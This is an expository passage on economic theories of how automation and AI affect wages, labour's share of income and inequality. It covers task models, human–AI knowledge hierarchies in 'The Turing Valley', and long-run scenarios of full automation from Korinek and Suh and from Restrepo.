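So far we have assumed that A's workers must stay in A's remaining tasks. In reality some of them can do B's work, and they will if it pays better. A's lower wage makes A the cheaper choice for some tasks that B used to do, which puts downward pressure on B's wage. B's workers then look for tasks that a third group does, and so on. Acemoglu and colleagues call these ripple effects.

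The model records all this in a table called the propagation matrix. Each entry θ_gj gives the effect on group g's wage of a fall in demand for group j, after every round of reshuffling. With ripples, the wage equation is

change in w_g = sum over all groups j of θ_gj × (change in y − fraction of tasks that group j loses)

Ripples make A's loss smaller, because other groups bear part of it. No other group can lose more from the automation of A's tasks than A does. Ripples don't change how much the average wage rises, since moving a task between two groups that can do it at the same cost saves nothing.

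In the two-group example, suppose firms can substitute between A's and B's workers more easily, with an elasticity of substitution of 2 instead of 1. When the machine is only just worth using, A's wage then falls by 2.6 percent instead of 5.1. If the two groups were perfect substitutes, neither wage would fall, and both would rise as soon as the machine got any cheaper.

But ripples can also hurt people whose tasks no machine can do. Suppose half of B, say warehouse workers, can do everything A does, and the other half, say nurses, cannot. A and the warehouse workers then compete for the same jobs, so they must earn the same wage. When the machine takes its tenth of A's tasks, that wage falls by 1.7 percent, while the nurses' wage rises by 5.3 percent. Acemoglu and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain how automating middle-paid jobs could have lowered pay at the bottom.

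In this model, automation therefore lowers a group's real wage only if the lost tasks are concentrated on that group or its close competitors, these workers cannot easily take up the work of unaffected groups, and the machines save little money. If A and B both lost a tenth of their tasks, for example, they would share the displacement and the gains equally, and neither could end up poorer.

How easily workers can change occupation depends partly on the period considered. Caselli and Manning prove that if workers can choose any occupation, so that pay differs only to compensate for longer training or unpleasant work, every worker gains from new technology. They consider this assumption a fair approximation because, over the years, employment has shifted enormously between occupations while relative wages have changed much less. The approximation is probably better for a school leaver choosing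 a career than for a fifty-year-old welder. American evidence also counts against easy movement within a working life. *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2021) finds that the groups that lost the most tasks to machines fell well behind the others in pay over nearly four decades.

### Automation compared with other new technology

In the task model, a tool that makes workers more productive can lower their pay. This suggests that the distinction economists often draw between technologies that replace workers and those that help, or "augment", them is too crude.

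The next table compares four technologies in the two-group economy. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is now 0.5, and the groups can't do each other's work. Each technology raises productivity by 1 percent and the income-weighted average wage by about 1.7 percent, so the rows differ only in how the gain is divided between the groups.

| Technology | A's wage | B's wage | Labour share |
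| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automation: machines take over 5% of A's tasks | −3.3% | +6.7% | down 1.0 point |
| Deepening: machines get 2.5% better at tasks they already do | +1.7% | +1.7% | up 0.5 points |
| A tool: A's workers get 3.3% more productive at their tasks | 0% | +3.3% | unchanged |
| New tasks: A gets new work equal to 5% of its old tasks | +6.7% | −3.3% | up 0.8 points |

The machines that take over A's tasks here cost less than half as much as A's labour, but A's wage still falls because tasks are complements. Even if the machines were free, A's wage would only return to about its original level.

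Group A doesn't benefit from a better tool for its own work. Suppose A drills holes and a better drill makes each worker faster. Firms don't need many more holes unless they also get more of everything else, so the price of a hole falls about as fast as the workers speed up. The benefit goes to group B, whose work is now relatively scarce. With an elasticity of 0.3, which Jones and Tonetti prefer, a tool that made A 10 percent more productive would cut A's wage by 7 percent and raise B's by 16 percent. If firms spent equally on every task, both groups would gain 5 percent.

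The equation for tools is

change in w_g = (1/σ) × (change in y − (1 − σ) × gain in group g's productivity)

and the second term is the loss from cheaper output. It does limit the damage: the loss from a tool is always in proportion to what the tool adds to productivity. Automation has no such limit, because a so-so machine can take a large part of a group's work and add almost nothing.

Ripples make tools more attractive to their users if the tools help with many kinds of work. If A became better at everything, including tasks that B does now, A could win some of those tasks. A lighter hammer helps with little besides hammering. Acemoglu and colleagues find it hard to think of a tool that helps with everything, and suggest a device that improves the sight of people with impaired vision.

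New tasks have the opposite effect to automation because they give a group of workers more kinds of work to spread its hours across. The invention of X-ray machines created radiology as an occupation, and smartphones and satellite navigation created ride-hailing. When radiographers spend part of the week on a new kind of scan, they do fewer of the old ones, which keeps the price of the old ones from falling.

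Acemoglu and colleagues expect that new tasks will usually raise every group's wage, but B's wage falls in the table. Spending moves from B's tasks to A's new ones, which don't raise productivity enough to make up for it. B would gain if the new tasks added about three times as much to productivity. Ripples would also help B, because A's workers become more expensive and firms give B some of the tasks that either group could do.

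Deepening is the only one of the four that raises both wages by the same percentage, and the increase is larger when machines already do a larger share of tasks. Suppose firms spend equally on every task and the price of all machines falls by 10 percent. Wages rise by 1.2 percent if machines do 10 percent of tasks, and by 7.3 percent if they do 40 percent. These figures leave out the effect of any further tasks that machines take over because of the lower price.

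*Automation and Polarization* (Acemoglu and Loebbing, 2026) combines deepening and takeover in one model, where a steady fall in the price of machines causes both. Tasks range from simple to complex, and workers from low-skilled to high-skilled. Wages are most likely to fall early on, when machines do few tasks and cheaper machines save little to offset the jobs people lose. As machines take on more tasks, each further price cut saves more, and eventually every group's real wage can rise.

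Which workers lose most changes as machines get cheaper. When low-skilled workers earn very little, firms have no reason to replace them, so they first automate tasks of middling complexity. Pay falls most, relative to other workers' pay, for those whose tasks are closest to the ones machines already do. If machines keep getting cheaper, they eventually cost less than even the lowest-paid workers and take over all the simple tasks too. The heaviest losses then shift to the least skilled. A high minimum wage makes this more likely because it raises the cost of having people do simple tasks.

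## Theory of firms in which people and AI solve problems together

When people and AI pass problems back and forth, better AI can lower wages even while it is still far worse than people. Improving AI at the things people do better can also raise wages, and the effect depends heavily on whether a person and an AI can combine half-finished answers. Task-based models leave out this exchange because they assume that firms know what each task involves and give it to the cheaper producer. But a tax adviser or an engineer often can't tell how hard a problem is until somebody has tried to solve it.

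In *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, Garicano (2000) explained that when it is hard to find out who can solve a problem, production workers learn to handle the common or easy ones and pass the rest to specialists. Economists have since used these "knowledge hierarchies" to study wage inequality, the growth of firms and offshoring, as Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2014) describe in *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*. In *The Turing Valley*, Ide and Talamàs add AI to such a firm and let each problem be difficult in two separate ways.

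### Four kinds of firm

Suppose the problems are tax cases, and each one takes some knowledge of tax law and some knowledge of the client's affairs. A case has a difficulty between 0 and 1 on each dimension. A person or machine can solve it alone only by knowing enough on both. If difficulty varies evenly and independently on the two dimensions, the share of cases that someone with knowledge x1 of the law and x2 of the client can solve is

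F(x) = x1 × x2

In this example people have knowledge h = (0.5, 0.6), so they solve 30 cases in 100. The AI has knowledge m = (0.9, 0.45), which is far more about law but less about clients, and it solves 40.5 cases in 100.

Each attempt at a case takes an hour, and a solved case brings in $100. Anyone who fails can ask for help, which takes c hours of the adviser's time (here half an hour) even if the adviser doesn't know the answer either. Neither side can tell in advance whether asking is worthwhile.

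Firms can organise the work in four ways. A person can work alone, a machine can work alone, one person can advise several machines that work on the cases, or one machine can advise several people who do. Advice between people or between machines doesn't help, because all people have the same knowledge and all machines have the same knowledge.

Ide and Talamàs assume that there are more machines than people can work with, so some machines always work alone. A machine working alone brings in F(m), and competition between firms makes that the rent for every machine:

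r = F(m)

That is $40.50 an hour here. People then take whichever role pays best. If S is the share of cases that a person and a machine can solve between them, a person can earn

- F(h) by working alone,
- n(m) × (S − F(m)) by advising machines,
- S − F(m)/n(h) by taking advice from a machine.

One person can advise n(m) = 1/(c × (1 − F(m))) machines. The machines fail at 59.5% of cases and each failure takes up half an hour, so one person can advise about 3.4 machines. Similarly, one machine can advise n(h), or about 2.9, people.

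The pay for advising machines is easier to understand in another form:

w = (1/c) × (S − F(m)) / (1 − F(m))

An adviser can answer 1/c requests an hour, and the fraction is the chance that the adviser can help with a machine's request. An adviser who answers two requests an hour and can help with a quarter of them earns $50.

### Partial and full solutions

The share S depends on how people and machines communicate. If they can share partial solutions, which Ide and Talamàs call superadditive communication, the AI can supply the law while the person supplies the facts about the client. Together they solve every case in which at least one of them can handle each difficulty, or 0.9 × 0.6 = 54 percent of cases.

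With full-solution (additive) communication, an adviser can help only by solving the whole case, so the team solves only the cases that the person or the machine could solve alone. These make up 48 percent of cases, which is 30 percent plus 40.5 percent, minus the 22.5 percent that both can solve.

The next table shows the effect of two improvements in the AI under each kind of communication.

| AI's knowledge (law, client) | AI alone solves | Together they solve | Best role for people | Wage |
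| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Partial solutions** | | | | |
| 0.90, 0.45 | 40.5% | 54% | advising machines | $45.40 |
| 0.90, 0.55 | 49.5% | 54% | taking advice | $36.70 |
| 0.95, 0.45 | 42.8% | 57% | advising machines | $49.80 |
| **Full solutions** | | | | |
| 0.90, 0.45 | 40.5% | 48% | taking advice | $33.80 |
| 0.90, 0.55 | 49.5% | 52% | taking advice | $34.70 |
| 0.95, 0.45 | 42.8% | 50.3% | taking advice | $35.30 |

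Giving the AI more legal knowledge raises the wage whether the AI asks people for help or advises them. The extra cases it can now handle involve law that is too hard for people, so it either stops sending them questions they could not have answered or gives them advice they could not have done without.

When people and machines can combine partial solutions, giving machines more knowledge of clients lowers the wage. The team still solves 54 cases in 100, since people already had that knowledge. But machines now solve nine more of those cases alone, so they rent for $9 an hour more. People can help with only 9 percent of the requests machines still make, down from 23 percent. People would now earn $17.80 an hour advising machines, so they take advice from machines instead and earn $36.70.

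With full solutions, the same improvement raises the wage slightly. Of the nine extra cases that the AI can solve, people could already do five, so the team gains four. The rent still goes up by $9, but a person asks for help with 70 percent of cases and uses half an hour of machine time for each, which comes to 0.35 of a machine-hour. The wage therefore rises by $4 − 0.35 × $9, or about 85 cents.

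### Who gains from full solutions

In this example, people gain from improvements in the AI's weak dimension only when machines advise them. If people advise the machines, full-solution communication pays them

w = h1 × (h2 − m2) / (c × (1 − m1 × m2))

where 1 stands for law and 2 for clients. This always falls as m2 rises. Suppose the AI's knowledge of clients is only 0.2. It then asks about 82 cases in 100, of which a person can solve 20, and the wage is $48.80. If that knowledge rises to 0.3, the AI asks about nine fewer cases, but people could have solved five of the nine. They can now help with 15 requests out of 73, and the wage drops to $41.10.

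People taking advice from machines earn

w = F(h) + m2 × [m1 × (1 − c × (1 − F(h))) − h1]

Working alone pays F(h), so people take the advice only if the term in square brackets is positive. A rise in m2 therefore raises the pay of anyone who chooses to take advice. In the example, people take advice only if the AI's legal knowledge exceeds 0.77.

The gain is also small compared with the earlier fall in the wage. If the AI has legal knowledge of 0.9 and knows nothing about clients, people advise it and earn $60. As its knowledge of clients rises to 0.38, the wage falls to about $33, and people switch from giving advice to taking it. The wage is still only $35 when the AI knows as much about clients as people do. Even if the AI knew everything about clients, the wage would be $58.50, still below the original $60.

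People who advise an AI can gain when it improves, if difficult cases tend to be difficult in both ways. Suppose an AI asks about 60 cases in 100, of which people can solve 15, so advising it pays $50 an hour. The AI then learns to solve 20 more cases. These are complicated and the law is hard too, so people could have solved only two of them. The AI now asks about 40 cases, of which people can solve 13, and the wage rises to $65. Although the AI improved at something people still do better, the main effect was to spare them cases they would have failed.

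### How the paper's claim changed

The first version of *The Turing Valley*, from August 2024, concluded that wages fall when AI improves at things it does worse than people and rise when it improves at things it does better. The title refers to Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person. Labour income plotted against the AI's knowledge in some dimension forms a valley, because income falls as AI approaches human ability and rises once AI has passed it.

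That version assumed that people and machines can combine partial solutions. According to an appendix, the results were nearly identical without this assumption, although the effect of improving AI's weak dimension became ambiguous if the AI was already ahead in the other one.

This exception makes up half of the January 2026 revision. Ide and Talamàs now limit the claim about falling wages to partial-solution communication. With full solutions, they say, improving AI where it is weak raises labour income if AI is far enough ahead where it is strong. Their explanation is that people who advise machines stop receiving questions they could not have answered. But when difficulty is evenly spread, these people always lose, however much law the AI knows, as the formula above shows. The explanation holds only in cases like those in the second example, where people could not have answered most of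 the questions that disappear.

The paper's latest abstract leads with the result that improving AI where people have the advantage can raise labour's marginal product, which is the opposite of the original claim. The mathematics has changed much less than the emphasis, because both results come from the same kind of model under different assumptions about communication.

According to the abstract, researchers also should not measure people's contribution by comparing a human–AI team with AI working alone. In the full-solution rows of the table, this gap shrinks from 7.5 cases in 100 to 2.5 when the AI learns more about clients, even though the wage rises. A researcher looking only at the gap might conclude that people had become two-thirds less valuable.

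### Why plentiful machines don't protect workers

The average-wage theorem of the last section does not apply here, because it holds only if firms can buy more machines at an unchanged cost. Ide and Talamàs instead fix the amount of computing power. They call it abundant, meaning only that there is more of it than people can work with. The spare machines still solve cases on their own, so every machine's rent rises with its ability.

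Suppose there are six machines for every person, with partial-solution communication, and the AI's knowledge of clients rises from 0.45 to 0.55. Total output rises by $45.30 for every hour a person works. The owners of the machines get $54 more and the worker gets $8.70 less. The owners gain more than the increase in output because the improvement makes their machines more valuable when they work alone, but doesn't help the team solve more cases.

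Making computing power easy to produce would not by itself restore the theorem. There would always be another case worth $100 for a new machine to work on, so firms would keep buying machines forever.

### Why weak AI already affects wages

In the translation example, a computer had no effect on wages until it broke even with a human translator. In these firms, people work with machines from the start, because even a machine that rarely succeeds can try a case and pass it to a person if it fails. Every improvement in the machines therefore changes both their rent and the cases they pass on.

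If the AI is worse than people in both dimensions, the kind of communication makes no difference, because people can solve every case that the AI can. The next table shows an AI that improves equally in law and in knowledge of clients, with the same people as before.

| AI's knowledge in both dimensions | AI alone solves | Wage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No machines at all | – | $30.00 |
| 0 | 0% | $60.00 |
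| 0.2 | 4% | $54.20 |
| 0.3 | 9% | $46.20 |
| 0.4 | 16% | $33.30 |
| 0.5 | 25% | $30.00 |
| 0.7 | 49% | $31.90 |
| 1 | 100% | $65.00 |

People can solve 30 percent of the cases, and an AI that can solve only 4 percent already lowers their pay by a tenth. The August 2024 version concludes that if AI starts out worse than people at everything and improves gradually, labour income must fall before it can rise. Voters might not accept this fall for gains that may never come. The paper suggests temporary income support, or requiring developers to improve AI by some minimum amount before they release a new model.

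The first two rows of the table make this less alarming. A machine with no knowledge doubles the wage, because it can take on a case and get help from a person, which takes half an hour of the person's time instead of an hour. It is hard to think of a real machine that can do all the work on a tax case except the thinking. The fall in wages in the model is the loss of this doubling. The wage never drops below the $30 that people earned without machines, since they can always go back to working alone. In the translation example, by contrast, workers ended up poorer than before the computer could translate.

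Still, workers may compare their pay with what they earned recently rather than with what they would earn without machines. If they are used to earning $54 with the help of a mediocre AI, a better AI that brings them back to $30 is a large pay cut.

### When machines run short

The 2024 version also considers a smaller supply of machines. A better AI fails less often, so each person can advise more machines. Once the AI is so good that there aren't enough machines to go around, the wage drops suddenly.

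Suppose people can combine partial solutions, there are 2.3 machines per person, and the AI's legal knowledge is 0.9. When the AI can solve 13 percent of cases alone, one person can advise exactly 2.3 machines, so everyone has enough machines. People earn $94 an hour and a machine rents for $13. If the AI improves even slightly more, firms want more machines than there are. They bid up the rent until some people are equally willing to take advice from a machine, an arrangement that uses far fewer machines. The rent jumps to $36 and the wage falls to $41.

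The drop is sudden because the model assumes that all people are alike and all machines are alike, so machines run short for everyone at the same moment. With more variety, the fall would presumably be gradual, but it would happen for the same reason. As long as there are spare machines, their owners can charge only what a machine would earn by itself, and people keep the whole gain from working with machines. Once machines run short, people have to share that gain with the owners.

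Two of the paper's policy conclusions follow from this. More computing power, or AI that needs less of it to run, helps workers keep the gain. But AI that is easier to consult can hurt workers, because when a request takes less time, each person can advise more machines, which can turn a surplus of machines into a shortage.

### Workers who know different things

The August 2024 version also works through an economy with two kinds of people. Four fifths are novices, who solve 18 cases in 100, and the rest are experts, who solve 45. The AI solves 20. Some novices ask experts for help and others ask machines.

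In this example, novices earn $17.90 and experts earn $66.70. Suppose the AI gets slightly better at something both groups do better than it does. Machines become more expensive, so novices who rely on them earn less, and novices who rely on experts have to accept the same lower pay. Each expert advises 2.43 novices and pays each of them less, so the expert gains $2.43 for every dollar each novice loses. But there are four novices for every expert, so total labour income falls.

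The original rule therefore still holds for total labour income with two kinds of people, if they can combine partial solutions with AI. Total labour income falls when AI improves where it is behind both groups, and rises when AI improves where it is ahead of both. Where AI is ahead of one group and behind the other, an improvement can raise or lower total labour income. The rule can fail for each group's income taken separately.

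*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) allows many more kinds of people, but only one dimension of knowledge. A person's knowledge is the share of problems they can solve alone. Before AI, people who know less become "workers", who try to solve problems, and people who know more become "solvers", who answer the workers' questions. The AI can do whatever a person with the same knowledge could do.

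The next table shows wages when knowledge is spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, a question again takes half an hour, and a solved problem is worth $100.

| Share of problems a person can solve alone | Wage without AI | Wage with AI that solves 42.5% | Wage with AI that solves 85% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | $35.70 | $26.70 | $42.50 |
| 50% | $62.30 | $50.00 | $64.40 |
| 85% | $100.40 | $147.80 | $85.00 |
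| 100% | $157.80 | $200.00 | $200.00 |
| Average | $69.20 | $76.00 | $71.30 |

The weaker AI competes with workers. The best solvers stop helping people and supervise machines instead. Someone who knows nothing used to ask a person who could solve 76 percent of problems, and now asks one who can solve 53 percent. Some former workers become solvers. Workers at the bottom lose a quarter of their pay, and people at the top gain about the same percentage.

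The stronger AI competes with solvers. People at the bottom gain 19 percent because it gives them better advice than they could get before. People who know as much as the AI lose, whatever its level of ability, because they now have perfect substitutes. Those who know the most always gain, since they can still solve problems that the machines can't.

The arrival of AI always raises total labour income in this model. If it didn't, the old firms, which don't use AI, could rehire everyone at a profit. But total labour income can be lower with stronger AI than with weaker AI. In the table, the average wage is 6 percent lower with the stronger AI, but the worst-paid workers are much better off with it.

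These guarantees fail in one case, when there is so much computing power that machines run out of problems to work on. Everyone who knows less than the AI then loses their job, and people who know more specialise in the problems that AI cannot solve.

Ide and Talamàs also compare AI that can work on its own with AI that can only give advice, whether because of its limits or regulation. AI that can only advise helps the least knowledgeable people most. It doesn't compete with them for work, and it is cheap because spare machines have no other use. With an AI that solves 85 percent of problems, a person who knows nothing would earn as much as $85 an hour if the AI cost nothing to use, compared with $42.50 if it could also work alone. The most knowledgeable people do worse, because they have no machines to supervise and must compete with AI to give advice. Total output is also lower because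 the spare machines go unused.

This distinction may explain why some studies find that AI helps the least skilled most, and others that it replaces them. Ide and Talamàs cite interviews and surveys from two professions as evidence that firms reorganise in the way the model predicts. Junior analysts in investment banks have less contact with senior partners now that AI does some of the work they used to do together. Lawyers who work on mergers said in 2022 that AI had taken over document review, which let junior lawyers spend more time on legal analysis and on clients. Both changes are what one would expect from the weaker AI in the table, but they are anecdotes and don't show what happened to pay.

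### Should AI be like people?

The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson argued in *The Turing Trap* (2022) that developers focus too much on making AI resemble people. An AI that imitates people is a substitute for them, so workers lose bargaining power and come to depend on whoever controls the technology. If AI instead does what people cannot do, workers still have labour to sell. Brynjolfsson thought engineers, managers and policymakers all had too much incentive to prefer AI that imitates people.

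*The Turing Valley* provides a model for checking this argument. With partial-solution communication, the tax advisers would earn most, $120 an hour, by advising an AI that knew all of the law and nothing about clients. They would earn $65 if the AI knew everything about both. This supports Brynjolfsson's argument, but the result depends on people being good at something. If the advisers knew only 1/6 of the law and 1/5 of clients' affairs, they would earn $40 with the AI that knew only the law and almost $52 with the one that knew everything, because they couldn't answer most of the first AI's questions.

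The advisers' earnings also depend on communication. If full solutions were communicated, the original tax advisers would earn $60 with the AI that knew only the law and $65 with the one that knew everything. When an adviser has to solve the whole case, the AI's legal expertise doesn't help a person who doesn't know enough law.

Even where the uneven AI is best for workers, hardly anyone would want to build it, because it cannot solve a single case alone and so earns no rent. With six machines per person, total output per hour of human work would be $120, compared with $665 under perfect AI. A government could transfer a tenth of the owners' income from perfect AI to workers, leaving them with $125 an hour, which is more than they could get from the AI that maximises wages. The argument for holding AI back in this model is therefore at least as much about who owns the machines and whether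 governments can tax them as it is about wages.

In *The Turing Transformation* (2023), Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, economists at the University of Toronto, raise another objection to Brynjolfsson's argument. They point out that a technology that replaces one group's skills can make another group's skills more valuable. Satellite navigation replaced the street knowledge that some taxi drivers had spent years acquiring, and let many people without that knowledge drive passengers for a living. They argue that whose tasks are automated matters more than whether AI copies people.

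The one-dimensional model gives them some support. When the AI could solve 85 percent of problems, people at that level earned 15 percent less and people at the bottom earned 19 percent more. But an AI that solved 42.5 percent of problems had the opposite effect, although it copied people just as closely. An AI that replaces scarce expertise can make it available to more people, whereas one that replaces routine work takes jobs from people who lack such expertise.

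### What the model leaves out

The main model fixes the price of a solved problem. A solved tax case is worth $100 no matter how many cases machines solve. If the price fell as the number of solved cases grew, people who worked alone would earn less, and wages could drop below their level without AI. People would also pay less for tax advice, which is the productivity effect of the task models. The model has neither effect, so it cannot show whether a fall in wages within one industry leaves workers poorer once prices have adjusted.

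Another important assumption is that a machine cannot tell which of its failures a person could fix. If it could, people would receive only questions they could answer. A tax adviser answering two useful questions an hour would then earn $200 an hour however good the AI was, as long as there were enough machines to supply the questions. In the full-solution example, this would take about 27 machines per person. That number grows as the AI catches up, so a shortage of machines would eventually lower the wage. With such an AI, better knowledge of clients could no longer help advisers by sparing them questions they couldn't answer.

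The comparison with task models also depends on what people and AI can communicate. When they can share partial solutions, the parts of a case fit together as tasks do. Ide and Talamàs note that better AI in its strong dimension then acts like deepening, and better AI in its weak dimension acts like a takeover of tasks. The comparison fails when people and AI can share only full solutions, because an AI that catches up with people can still raise their pay by making the team more productive.

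Nobody has yet tested the model against data on wages. Studies of human–AI teams usually report only how well the team does, which is not enough to tell partial from full solutions. To tell them apart, researchers would have to give the same problems to people alone, to AI alone and to both together, and count the problems that only the team solved. In the tax example, there would be six such problems in every 100 with partial solutions and none with full solutions.

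## Theory of the long run: investment, continuing automation and full automation

Wages can keep rising while machines continue to take over tasks, but only if people build machines fast enough and some tasks always need a person. If either condition fails, the wage can fall to the cost of having a machine do the same work. Labour's share of income can shrink towards zero whether or not wages rise.

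In the translation example, a fixed number of computers took over three tasks, and automation then stopped. Over several decades, people would invest part of the extra income in more computers, which would also take over other tasks. More machines raise the wage and automating more tasks can lower it, so the wage depends on which happens faster.

### The race between automation and investment

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, rank tasks by how much computation a machine needs to do them. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do everything people can do. Adding up a spreadsheet takes little computation, while walking over rough ground, which people find easy, takes a lot. Machines can do every task that needs less than a certain amount of computation, and that amount rises each year. In those tasks, one machine does as much as one worker.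 Tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 in the simulations.

If K is the number of machines, L the number of workers and Φ the share of tasks that machines can do, people earn more than machines as long as

K/L > Φ/(1 − Φ)

The right side is the number of automated tasks for every human task. If the condition fails, there are too many people for the tasks that only people can do, so some do tasks that machines can also do. Since a machine could replace any of these workers, everyone's wage equals the rent on a machine.

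In Korinek and Suh's simulations, machines can do 61 percent of tasks at the start, there are 4.6 machines per worker, and workers get 66 percent of income. The next table starts from these values and a wage of $30.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Wage if nobody builds more machines | Machines needed to keep the wage at $30 (start = 1) | Wage with unlimited machines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
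| 61% | $30.00 | 1.0 | $70 |
| 70% | $24.90 | 1.2 | $119 |
| 80% | $13.30 | 1.8 | $267 |
| 90% | $10.70 | 3.5 | $1,070 |
| 95% | $10.70 | 7.2 | $4,280 |
| 100% | $10.70 | impossible | $10.70 |

Without investment, the wage is lowest when machines can do 82 percent of tasks. With unlimited machines, output depends only on how much people produce in the tasks machines can't do, and people do more of each task when they have fewer to cover. The possible gain from investment therefore grows with each task automated, except the last. Once machines can do every task, the wage is $10.70 however many machines there are.

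This economy is already slightly past the point where automation alone stops helping workers. With 4.6 machines per worker, the wage would be highest if labour got 71 percent of income. Autor and Kausik concluded the opposite for their twelve countries, where they judged labour's share too high. The two calculations rest on different assumptions about how productive machines are at the tasks they take over, and nobody has measured this well.

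Korinek and Suh also work out what fraction of output people must save to hold the wage steady while automation continues:

s = [Φ/(1−Φ) + 1/(1−σ) − σ/(1−σ) × (k/ℓ)^((1−σ)/σ)] × K/Y × (growth rate of Φ)

Here k is the number of machines on each automated task and ℓ is the number of workers on each human task. The first two terms in the brackets come from the displacement effect, which is stronger when few human tasks remain. The third is the productivity effect, which is stronger when machines are plentiful. To hold the wage at $30, people must save about 2 percent of output at the start for each percentage point of tasks automated in a year, and about 20 percent by the time machines do 90 percent of tasks. Both figures leave out the cost of replacing worn-out machines.

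### How fast is too fast

If there is always a harder task that only people can do, automation can go on forever without finishing. Korinek and Suh model this by having machines take over a constant fraction, a, of the remaining human tasks every year. The outcome depends on how a compares with the rate at which people are willing to add machines in the long run:

G = (A − ρ − δ)/η

A is a machine's yearly output, as a fraction of its cost, once machines do nearly everything. ρ is how impatient people are, δ is how quickly machines wear out, and η is how reluctant people are to postpone consumption. With Korinek and Suh's values, G is 18 percent a year.

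Wages grow fastest when a equals (1 − σ) × G, or 9 percent a year. Below that, wages grow by a/(1 − σ), so faster automation raises wage growth. If machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks a year, wages grow by 2 percent a year, roughly the rate rich countries have experienced, and the labour share settles above zero. Between 9 and 18 percent, investment limits growth. Wages still grow, by (G − a)/σ, but more slowly than output, so the labour share falls to zero. (In the paper's proposition it rises to one, which must be a slip.) Above 18 percent, the wage collapses to what a machine earns.

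These limits are high because the model assumes that machines return half their cost every year, which makes them a very profitable investment. If they returned 20 percent, G would be 3 percent, and wages would collapse if machines took over more than 3 percent of the remaining tasks a year. Korinek and Suh use one half as a conventional value, so the existence of the limits is more reliable than their size.

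The computing power used to train the largest AI systems doubled about every six months in the decade before the paper. If the difficulty of the tasks that machines can do rose at the same pace, wage growth would start to slow once each doubling made it possible for machines to do more than about 4.5 percent of the remaining tasks.

All of this assumes identical workers. Korinek and Suh also consider workers who differ in the hardest task they can do. Once machines can do the hardest task a worker can do, that worker earns what a machine earns. The shrinking minority who can still do harder tasks than machines can earn ever more, so total labour income can grow while most people's pay collapses.

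### When machines can do everything

The brain can do only a limited amount of computation, so perhaps the range of human tasks is limited too. In that case, no amount of saving prevents wages from collapsing. Korinek and Suh simulate full automation over 20 years and over five. In the 20-year case, wages rise slightly and then collapse before machines can do every task. In the five-year case, they collapse after about three years. Output then grows by 18 percent a year while the wage stays constant.

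They also simulate a wave of AI that quickly automates much office work but leaves a long tail of harder tasks. The wage collapses as before, but around the ninth year there are enough machines for labour to be scarce again, and the wage starts to rise.

A government that cared only about wages would do nothing for the first 14 years of the 20-year scenario and then hold automation back. Wages would keep growing instead of collapsing, but the economy would eventually produce only a small fraction of what it could have. Workers would therefore do better with full automation and a modest share of the income from machines, if they could rely on getting it.

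### A wage floor set by computing power

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that AI will eventually be able to do any work, given enough computing power, or "compute", and that the supply of compute keeps growing. Restrepo divides work into two kinds, bottleneck and supplementary. To keep growing, the economy needs ever more bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure, and science; otherwise the price of that work rises without limit. The economy can grow without supplementary work, such as crafts, hospitality, literature and perhaps academic economics.

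AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, alone or alongside people. If only people did it, the price of that work would keep rising as the rest of the economy grew, until it exceeded the cost of using AI. This is compatible with comparative advantage, which left the wiring to people in the car plant. When the AI part of the economy is large enough, it produces everything people produce, so it also sets the price of their work.

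Suppose an AI needs 20 hours of a chip's time to do an hour of an accountant's work, and a chip produces $2 an hour in its other uses. The accountant then earns $40 an hour, because each hour of her work frees chip time that produces $40 elsewhere. If the number of chips grows a hundredfold, output grows almost a hundredfold too, but an extra chip still produces $2 an hour and the accountant still earns $40.

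Autor's lecture slides *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describe this as a change from multiplying to adding. Today compute and labour multiply each other. If labour's share of income is 60 percent and every task gets a fixed share of spending, doubling compute raises both output and wages by about a third. After AGI, labour merely adds to output, and more compute leaves the wage unchanged.

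The labour share therefore falls to zero. It is 50 percent when computers can do as much work as all people together, and 1 percent when they can do 99 times as much. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and that all the world's computers together could perform about 10^21 a second in 2023. By that measure, all people together can still do far more than computers, but the long-run estimate for computers is 10^54 operations a second.

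People who do supplementary work that firms have not automated with AI earn less than it would cost to replace them with compute. If they earned more than that, firms would automate their work.

Even after full automation, the wage floor still depends on whether AI improves at all tasks or only at one group's tasks. If AI needed half as much compute for every task, an hour of compute would produce twice as much and the accountant would still earn $40. If AI needed half as much compute only for accounting, and the accountant could do nothing else, the wage would fall by almost half.

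#### Can workers end up poorer than today?

Restrepo proves that total wages under AGI are never lower than in an economy without compute. Workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they did before, so they must earn at least as much in the AI economy. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) object in *Discussion*, a published comment on Restrepo's chapter, that the world already has a lot of automation, and that going from partial to full automation might not help workers.

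Korinek and Suh's numbers support the objection. After full automation, workers earn $10.70, the same as they would earn with no machines. Restrepo's guarantee therefore holds, but their wage is 64 percent below the initial $30, because that wage depended on machines that could not run without people.

Whether such a fall happens depends on what limits AI. If AI can already do a task but there is too little compute to do it cheaply, AI takes over only once people's pay has risen to match the cost of using it. Restrepo shows that total wages rise throughout in this case, although each group's pay dips whenever AI takes over one of its tasks. If compute is plentiful but AI cannot yet do some tasks, people can earn far more than AI would cost, and they lose the difference when AI becomes able to do their last remaining task. Korinek and Suh's wage collapses are of this kind.

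#### When AI also does research

In the basic version of Restrepo's model, the wage stops growing because people and chips never get more productive. If AI also does science, output per hour of work and per chip keeps rising, and the equations imply that the wage rises with it. Suppose compute grows by 30 percent a year and sustaining the same rate of progress takes three percent more research effort each time technology improves by one percent. Output then grows by 40 percent a year and wages by 10 percent. The labour share still goes to zero because wages grow more slowly than output.

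In Korinek and Suh's version, automated research makes growth accelerate without limit, and wages accelerate too. They warn that scarce resources would probably slow both research and production eventually.

### Machines that learn from the work people do

Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, study machines that improve by learning from data, which firms collect whenever anyone does a task. A machine's productivity at a task is proportional to D^η, where D is the amount of data and η is between 0 and 1, so each additional unit of data raises productivity by less.

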